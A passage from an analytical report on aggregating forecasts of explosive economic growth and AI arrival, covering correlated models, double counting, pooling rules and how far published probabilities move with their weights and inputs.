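Independent forecasts would give σ²/*n*. The correlated set is therefore as accurate as a smaller number of independent forecasts, the effective number:

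effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

Five forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 count as 5/4.2, or about 1.2.

| Number of forecasts | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

As the number of forecasts grows, the effective number of independent forecasts approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between forecasts. With a correlation of 0.8, even a thousand forecasts are equivalent to no more than 1.25 independent ones.

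Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this problem in general, mainly for normally distributed errors. They showed that a set of dependent sources carries the same information as fewer independent ones, and derived upper limits on how precise the combined information can be. They also found that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly when errors are positively correlated.

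For example, suppose five models each date the start of explosive growth with a typical error of 20 years. If their errors were independent, the average would have a typical error of about 9 years. With a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, it is about 18 years, so adding four models to the first barely improves the estimate. The five dates may fall close together only because the models share data, so their agreement doesn't show that the estimate is precise.

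Nobody can measure ρ for forecasts of growth to 2100, because none of them has a record of errors, but the overlap map gives a rough idea of it. Two power laws fitted to versions of Roodman's series should have a ρ near one. A power law and a growth model whose parameters come from data on chips and research should have a lower ρ, though both would be wrong if, say, an energy shortage stopped growth from accelerating.

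### When sharing data does no harm

Bayesian model averaging scores every model on the same data, but it uses that data only once, to divide the weight among the models. Double counting occurs only if the priors already reflect the data, as in the 20% example, or if a forecaster combines the result with another judgement based on the same data.

A linear pool averages the models' probabilities, so it doesn't multiply evidence. If a power law and a growth model both give explosive growth a probability of 60%, their pool gives 60% whether they share all their data or none. The forecaster risks double-counting, though, by then raising the figure because the models agree. Squaring the odds, for instance, would turn 60% into 69%. That would be right for two forecasters who started at even odds and saw separate evidence, but not for two models fitted to the same historical record.

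A linear pool can count the same idea several times. The next table illustrates this by combining four forecasts of explosive growth by 2100 from earlier in the report: 0.1% from the record since 1900, 50% from Davidson's multiplier model, 95% from Roodman's power law and 60% from the growth model. Roodman fitted his power law to four versions of the output data, so the last column lists it four times, with 95% each time for simplicity.

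| How the forecaster sets the weights | Power law listed once | Power law listed four times |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on every model | 51% | 70% |
| A third each on the modern record, the long record and the growth model | 44% | 49% |
| Half on the modern record, half on everything else | 34% | 41% |

With equal weights on every model, listing the same idea three more times adds 19 points, although the forecaster has learned nothing.

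Forecasts of steady growth can be overcounted in the same way. Most of the projections to 2100 that Davidson reviewed assume steady technological progress, and all of them take the number of workers from outside the model, often from United Nations figures. If ten such papers agree on growth near 3%, it is mostly because they share the same assumption. The survey of economists he relies on is not a fully independent source either, because the economists saw twentieth-century growth figures before they answered.

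### Evidence from outside the growth series

A growth model adds independent evidence to a trend extrapolation to the extent that data other than the growth record support the model. The best-known evidence of this kind is Kremer's comparison of regions that lost contact with one another when the last ice age ended.

The comparison needs isolated regions because ideas spread. Kremer points out that Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but is richer because it can use what the rest of the world has invented. If people everywhere can use the same inventions, a country's population is a poor predictor of its technology. Rising seas isolated some populations from about 10,000 BCE to 1500 CE, which made the test possible.

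Kremer ranked the regions by early population, using land area on the assumption that more land meant more people. Collins's *More people, more ideas* gives the order as the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. According to a passage from Kremer in Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic*, the Old World had the most advanced technology around 1500, followed by the Americas, with the farming, cities and calendars of the Aztecs and Maya. Mainland Australia had hunters and gatherers, and Tasmania lacked even Australian tools such as the boomerang and bone needles. Flinders Island's population had died out long before, for reasons still unclear, according to Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*.

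This test doesn't use the world population series, so it avoids the overlap. In that series, population grew over time, so technology might have sped up for reasons unrelated to the number of people. Comparing five separate histories over the same period can also distinguish these explanations, which the world series can't do.

How much the observed order of the regions adds to the evidence for the feedback loop depends on the alternative explanation. Five regions can be ranked in 120 ways, so pure chance would produce the observed order one time in 120. If the feedback loop would produce it half the time, the likelihood ratio is 60, which raises a 10% prior to 87%. But a larger region also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, an objection Davidson raises about Eurasia. If that alone would produce the same order half the time, the likelihood ratio is one and the prior stays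 at 10%.

The comparison also covers only half of the loop, the link from people to ideas. It can't show whether AI workers would produce ideas as people do, or whether more output would lead to more AI workers.

Twentieth-century research productivity is a second source. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared US productivity growth between 1930 and 2015 with research spending, and the value of 0.32 that Erdil and Besiroglu use for *r* is based on the result. The result can also be expressed as an exponent for how invention responds to existing technology. That exponent is −2.1, whereas Jones set it at 0.5 and Kremer estimated it at 0.4.

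With an exponent of 0.5, doubling the level of technology makes a given research effort produce 41% more new technology. With an exponent of −2.1, the same doubling cuts it by about three quarters. The two growth models based on long-run history give similar results, as expected given their data, but direct measurement of modern research does not match either.

This doesn't refute the loop. Roodman recalculated the exponent in terms of money spent on research and got about −3. In his four-input example, growth still accelerates unless the exponent is below −9. The modern data support the claim that growth would accelerate if output could buy more of every input, including workers, but they also suggest that it would accelerate more slowly than a model fitted to ancient history implies.

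Even this evidence isn't fully separate from the trend fits, because productivity growth comes from the same US output figures that the modern trend uses. The new information is research spending, which rose enormously while productivity growth did not.

### Grouping models and holding data back

The simplest remedy is to sort the models into groups and give each group a weight for its members to share. In the table above, grouping cut the effect of the three extra power laws from 19 points to between 5 and 7. Some effect remained because the extra versions still outweighed Davidson's multiplier model inside their group. Putting the four power laws in their own subgroup would remove the rest.

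The overlap map helps to decide which group a growth model belongs in. A model that takes its parameters from Jones's 2001 fit should share a group with the power law, since both describe the same long record. A model like Erdil and Besiroglu's, with a parameter from modern research, has a stronger case for its own group. In the illustration this choice moves the answer from 34% to 44%, so it needs a justification. People can also group models by theory instead of data. Davidson lists two arguments for explosive growth, one from models of very long-run growth and one from models of the modern economy with machines that can replace workers. They use different data, but he notes that both depend on increasing returns to inputs that output can buy.

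A stricter remedy is to set the parameters without using part of the record and then check the model against that part. Roodman did something close to this with the refits mentioned earlier, which used only the data before each observation. The refits often failed for the earliest dates because there was so little data, and they became stable only around 1500, which leaves about 15 observations for testing.

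Roodman also considered testing the model on separate regions before 1500, which would have been an independent check. But Eurasia makes up most of the world total, so fitting the model to Eurasia alone changes little. For the Americas before contact with Europe, McEvedy and Jones give figures for only seven dates, which he thinks are too few and too uncertain for a separate fit. He thinks the same of the figures for Africa.

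It may also be too late to use the long historical record as an independent test of growth theory as a whole, since economists have known for decades that population growth accelerated. Kremer's account partly answers this concern. Theories in which more people produce more ideas came from the observation that an invention costs the same however many people use it. In 1993, economists usually dismissed the implication that larger populations innovate faster, because it seemed to conflict with the facts. Since most users of these theories thought they were wrong about population, the theories had not been designed to fit population history, and the fit Kremer found should count as evidence once.

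The only output figures a model's maker could not have used are those from after its publication. Growth of about 3% since 2020 counts against Roodman's power law, which implied more than twice that. It barely changes the case for a growth model in which the feedback loop restarts only when AI can do most human work, because that model also predicts ordinary growth until then.

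## How far published probabilities move with the weights

Most readers will disagree with at least one choice behind a published probability, so they need to know how much the probability would change if they made that choice differently. For a linear pool, they can calculate this in one line.

### The gap times the change in weight

With *p*₁ again standing for the growth model's probability, *p*₂ for the trend fit's and *w* for the growth model's weight, the linear pool is *p*₂ + *w* × (*p*₁ − *p*₂), so

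change in the pooled probability = change in *w* × (*p*₁ − *p*₂).

In the running illustration the gap is 60% − 0.1%, or about 60 points, so shifting ten points of weight moves the combined probability by six points. If the other forecast came from Davidson's multiplier model, which gives about 50%, the same shift would move it by only one point. The weights therefore matter more when the models disagree more. With more than two models, *p*₂ becomes the weighted average of all the others.

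A change in a model's probability moves the pooled probability by that change times the model's weight. If the growth model has a weight of 20%, lowering its probability from 60% to 30% lowers the pooled probability by six percentage points. Halving its weight to 10% instead has the same effect only if the other models assign a probability of zero.

The pool reaches a probability *t* when the weight is (*t* − *p*₂)/(*p*₁ − *p*₂). Open Philanthropy cared whether the probability of explosive growth was above 10%, and in the illustration it is once the growth model's weight passes about 17%.

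Raising the growth model's weight from 1% to 2% adds only 0.6 percentage points to the pooled probability but nearly doubles it, from 0.7% to 1.3%.

With the logarithmic pool, by contrast, each ten points of weight added to the growth model multiply the pooled odds by the same factor, about 2.1 in the illustration. Raising the growth model's weight from 10% to 20% increases the probability only from 0.2% to 0.4%, while raising it from 90% to 100% increases the probability from 42% to 60%. A forecaster who uses this rule and gives the growth model most of the weight therefore has to justify the last few points much more carefully than the first few.

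### Davidson's figure with other inputs

Davidson's probability of explosive growth is roughly the chance that advanced enough AI arrives by 2080 multiplied by the chance that growth then explodes. He cites estimates of the first probability that range from 15% to 70%. Two of them come from a survey of AI researchers, whose average answer was about 30% or about 60% depending on how the question described full automation. The next table shows each estimate multiplied by three values for the second probability: one third (his lower bound), one half, and 60% (from his appendix).

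| Chance of human-level AI by 2080 | × one third | × one half | × 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (Davidson's earlier report) | 5% | 7.5% | 9% |
| 30% (survey, one wording) | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| 45% (Davidson's combined figure) | 15% | 22.5% | 27% |
| 60% (survey, other wording) | 20% | 30% | 36% |
| 70% (Cotra's best guess) | 23% | 35% | 42% |

(The products leave out his 2% chance of an explosion without such AI, which adds less than two points.)

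Davidson thought he might give 15% or 60% on another day. The table easily reaches 15% but never 60%, which would take something like an 80% chance of the AI and the 75% chance of an explosion that he would have picked directly. His upper figure is therefore coherent, but it requires him to be more optimistic about both steps.

His weights on the three sources for the AI's arrival account for little of this range. Equal weights would lower his total from about 28% to 23%. Putting all the weight on one source would give between 11% and 31%, depending on the source, and no other weighting could go outside those limits because a linear pool always lies between its lowest and highest inputs.

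He lowered the 70% from Cotra's framework to 50%, which is within her own range of 40% to 90%, mostly because he gave less weight than she did to the paths on which AI arrives soonest. Had he kept her 70%, his total would have been about 36%, eight points higher. That difference is larger than the effect of switching to equal weights, and readers can't see it from the three weights alone.

### The input that has moved since 2021

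The chance of the AI arriving is the easier number to update. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports spring 2026 forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group that includes AI scientists, people from industry and economists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance that this happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

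Multiplying these gives about 60% by 2065, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The figure for Davidson's deadline of 2080 must then lie between 60% and 80%. (This is rough, because the product of two medians need not be anyone's actual opinion.)

| Chance that growth explodes, given the AI | With Davidson's 45% | With the panel's 60% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 15% | 20% to 27% |
| One half | 22.5% | 30% to 40% |
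| 60% | 27% | 36% to 48% |

Updating this one input therefore raises the product by at least a third and possibly by more than three quarters.

The two definitions differ, however. Davidson's virtual worker must be able to do every task that people can do remotely. The panel's AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, but only on 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it. It may also cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. If explosive growth depends on automating the last tenth of the tasks, AI could meet the panel's definition without causing it. Few firms would replace people with AI that cost five times as much, and the feedback loop from output to AI workers would be weak until the price fell. For both reasons, the panel's figure probably overstates the chance of a virtual worker by the same date.

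Other differences push the opposite way. The panel's AGI has to be on sale, which excludes a system that a company uses only for its own research. A majority of the panel also has to agree that AGI exists, which could take years of argument after it is built. Questions about what a panel will agree on are easy to misreport. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after a reader explained an error involving this kind of question.

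The panel may be underestimating how fast AI will progress. Its median expert forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR had measured an Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Individual forecasts have not all moved in one direction since 2021, though. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks forecasters who moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in the first months of 2026. A figure from one survey used in place of Davidson's 45% will therefore probably need updating too.

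The chance of an explosion given the AI has not moved comparably. Erdil and Besiroglu left theirs unchanged in 2024, and the economists surveyed in 2025–26 still expected modest growth even after rapid progress in AI. If the chance of the AI is 45%, raising it by ten points adds 5.8 points to Davidson's total, while raising the chance of an explosion by ten points adds 4.5. If the chance of the AI is 70%, raising the chance of an explosion by ten points adds seven. As people become more confident that the AI will arrive, the forecast therefore depends more on disagreements about the economics, where there is much less new evidence.

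### Eight people weighting the same five models

Davidson's remark about other days describes one person's uncertainty. *Literature review of TAI timelines* (Sevilla, Wynroe and Atkinson, 2023) shows how far weights differ between people, by reporting how several Epoch AI staff weighted the same models. These models forecast when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive, not how fast the economy will grow, but the weighting problem is the same.

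Three of the five models take an outside view, and they put the probability of AI by 2100 at 15% to 21%. They include Davidson's earlier report and a model that builds on Hanson's growth modes. The two inside-view models give 78% and 88%. The first is Cotra's framework, which estimates the computing power AI would need from comparisons with brains and evolution. The second estimates when people could copy a human brain in software.

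Eight staff members estimated the probability that each model's assumptions and method were essentially accurate, and Epoch AI rescaled each person's estimates to add up to one. The review prints these weights. The last column below shows the weights multiplied by the models' probabilities, a calculation the review does not show.

| Staff member | Weight on Cotra's framework | Weight on the three outside-view models | Implied chance of AI by 2100 |
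|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 69% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 65% |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 62% |
| 7 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 49% |
| 8 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 49% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 46% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 44% |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 33% |

Colleagues at one organisation weighted the same five models differently and reached probabilities from 33% to 69%. The sensitivity formula predicts a spread of about 38 points, close to the actual 36, because Cotra's framework gives a probability about 55 points above the average of the other models and the weights on it differ by 0.69.

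The published average was 54%. Multiplying the average weights by the five probabilities gives 51%, and the review's figure differs because it fits a smooth curve to each model first. If all eight people accepted Davidson's 60% for an explosion, their probabilities of explosive growth by 2100 would range from 20% to 41%. Those figures are a little high, since AI that arrived in the 2090s would leave hardly any time for growth to speed up.

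The same people also weighted five judgement-based forecasts, including those of Metaculus and a team of successful forecasters called Samotsvety. These range from 67% to 97% for 2100. Combining them with each person's weights, using the geometric mean of odds that the review applies to judgements, gives 85% to 92%. The weights again varied a good deal, for example from 0.05 to 0.47 on Cotra's personal forecast, but they mattered much less because the forecasts were closer together.

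With the average weights, the linear and logarithmic pools both give a 51% chance of AI by 2100. Sevilla and his co-authors warn that the combined timelines are sensitive to the weights and "even more so to choice of aggregation methodology", but that does not hold for this probability. The two pools agree here because none of the five models gives a probability close to zero, and the probabilities fall on both sides of 50%. The pools would differ more if one of the forecasts were near zero, like the 0.1% trend fit in the running illustration.

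Rescaling the weights to sum to one also hides any probability that none of the models is accurate. Someone who gave each of the five models a 10% chance of being essentially accurate would have ended up with a 20% weight on each, and the 50% chance that none was accurate would have been left out of the forecast. A sixth option for "none of these" would have preserved it.

In other cases, the weights hardly matter. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, forecasts when AI will be able to replace the human programmers at a leading AI company. It sets the requirement in three ways, based on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, how much AI speeds up engineers, and AI companies' revenue. Each author weights the three methods and mixes the results. One author, Daniel Kokotajlo, found that all three gave him basically the same answer, so no choice of weights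 would have changed his forecast much.

He took this as some reason for more confidence, but it is a fairly weak one, because he had guessed the parameters for all three methods himself and all three feed into the same larger model. According to the update, its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views when they chose parameters, though they mostly tried not to look at the results first.

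### A forecast that printed its alternatives

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) is an example of good reporting from a neighbouring subject. It forecasts how many AI models will exceed the training computation thresholds that governments use in regulation, such as the 10²⁵ calculations in the European Union's AI Act. The forecast needed a growth rate for the computing power that goes into AI, and Kumar and Manning had two estimates. Extending the trend from 2017 to 2023 gave growth of 6.3 times a year, while a forecast built up from chip production, chip efficiency and the share of chips used for AI gave 3.4 times.

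The paper gives the trend a weight of 0.25 and the other forecast 0.75, calls this a subjective choice, and repeats the full analysis with other weights in an appendix.

| Weight on the historical trend | Combined growth per year | Median number of models above 10²⁵ by end of 2028 | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7 times | 150 | 64 | 15 |
| 25% (main forecast) | 4.1 times | 165 | 81 | 27 |
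| 33% | 4.4 times | 178 | 87 | 30 |
| 50% | 4.9 times | 195 | 101 | 41 |

Multiplying the weight by five raises the count of models above the European threshold of 10²⁵ calculations by 30% and nearly triples the count above the highest threshold, 10²⁷. A regulator can therefore ignore the argument over weights when planning for the European threshold, but not when planning for the highest one.

The appendices also test other choices, some of which matter more than the weights. Assuming that smaller models get a larger share of the computing power raises the median for the lowest threshold to as much as 359. Drawing the size of the largest model from a different distribution lowers it to 137. The table of weights alone therefore makes the forecast look steadier than it is.

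Printing the alternatives also helps readers catch mistakes. One caption gives the two weights in reverse order, which is clear because the counts in it are lower than in the main forecast. Two other tables, for different changes to the model, contain identical numbers, so one is presumably a copying error.

Kumar and Manning average the two growth rates and then add random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5. The historical rate of 6.3 is more than four standard deviations above the average of 4.1, so their 90% range excludes it, even though they give the trend a quarter of the weight. Running the model with each rate separately and mixing the results would have kept the historical rate in the range.

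### What to publish with the number

Anyone who publishes a combined probability of explosive growth should give readers enough to redo the sum. That means at least four things:

- Each model's own probability, with the exact event, the deadline and any conditions.
- The weights, including any discount applied to a model before weighting it, and whether the forecaster chose them before seeing the result.
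- The pooling rule.
- A table of results under other inputs, weights and rules that a reasonable critic might prefer.

The conditions attached to published forecasts cause a surprising amount of confusion. Erdil and Besiroglu, for example, misread Davidson's 30% as conditional on advanced AI, when the conditional probability he gave was twice as high. The AI Futures Project had implied in earlier material that its dates allowed for political and other non-technical delays, though some of its authors were assuming none. It now says its forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

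Forecasters who adjust a model's output by judgement should publish both figures. In the same update, one author's model gave a 70% chance of the programmer-replacing AI by January 2030. He thought that was too confident and published 60%, with his reasons. A reader who disagrees with his reasons can use the 70% instead.

For the running illustration, with 0.1% from the trend fit, a table of alternatives needs only three rows.

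| Weight on the growth model | Linear pool, growth model says 60% | Linear pool, growth model says 30% | Logarithmic pool, growth model says 60% | Logarithmic pool, growth model says 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 12% | 6% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 30% | 15% | 3.7% | 2.0% |

The forecaster should still say which cell they believe and why, since otherwise readers will pick the one they like. The pooling rule matters most in this table, because choosing the logarithmic pool cuts the answer by a factor of 7 to 30, while halving the growth model's probability at most halves the answer. A forecaster with limited space should therefore explain the choice of rule before defending the exact weight.
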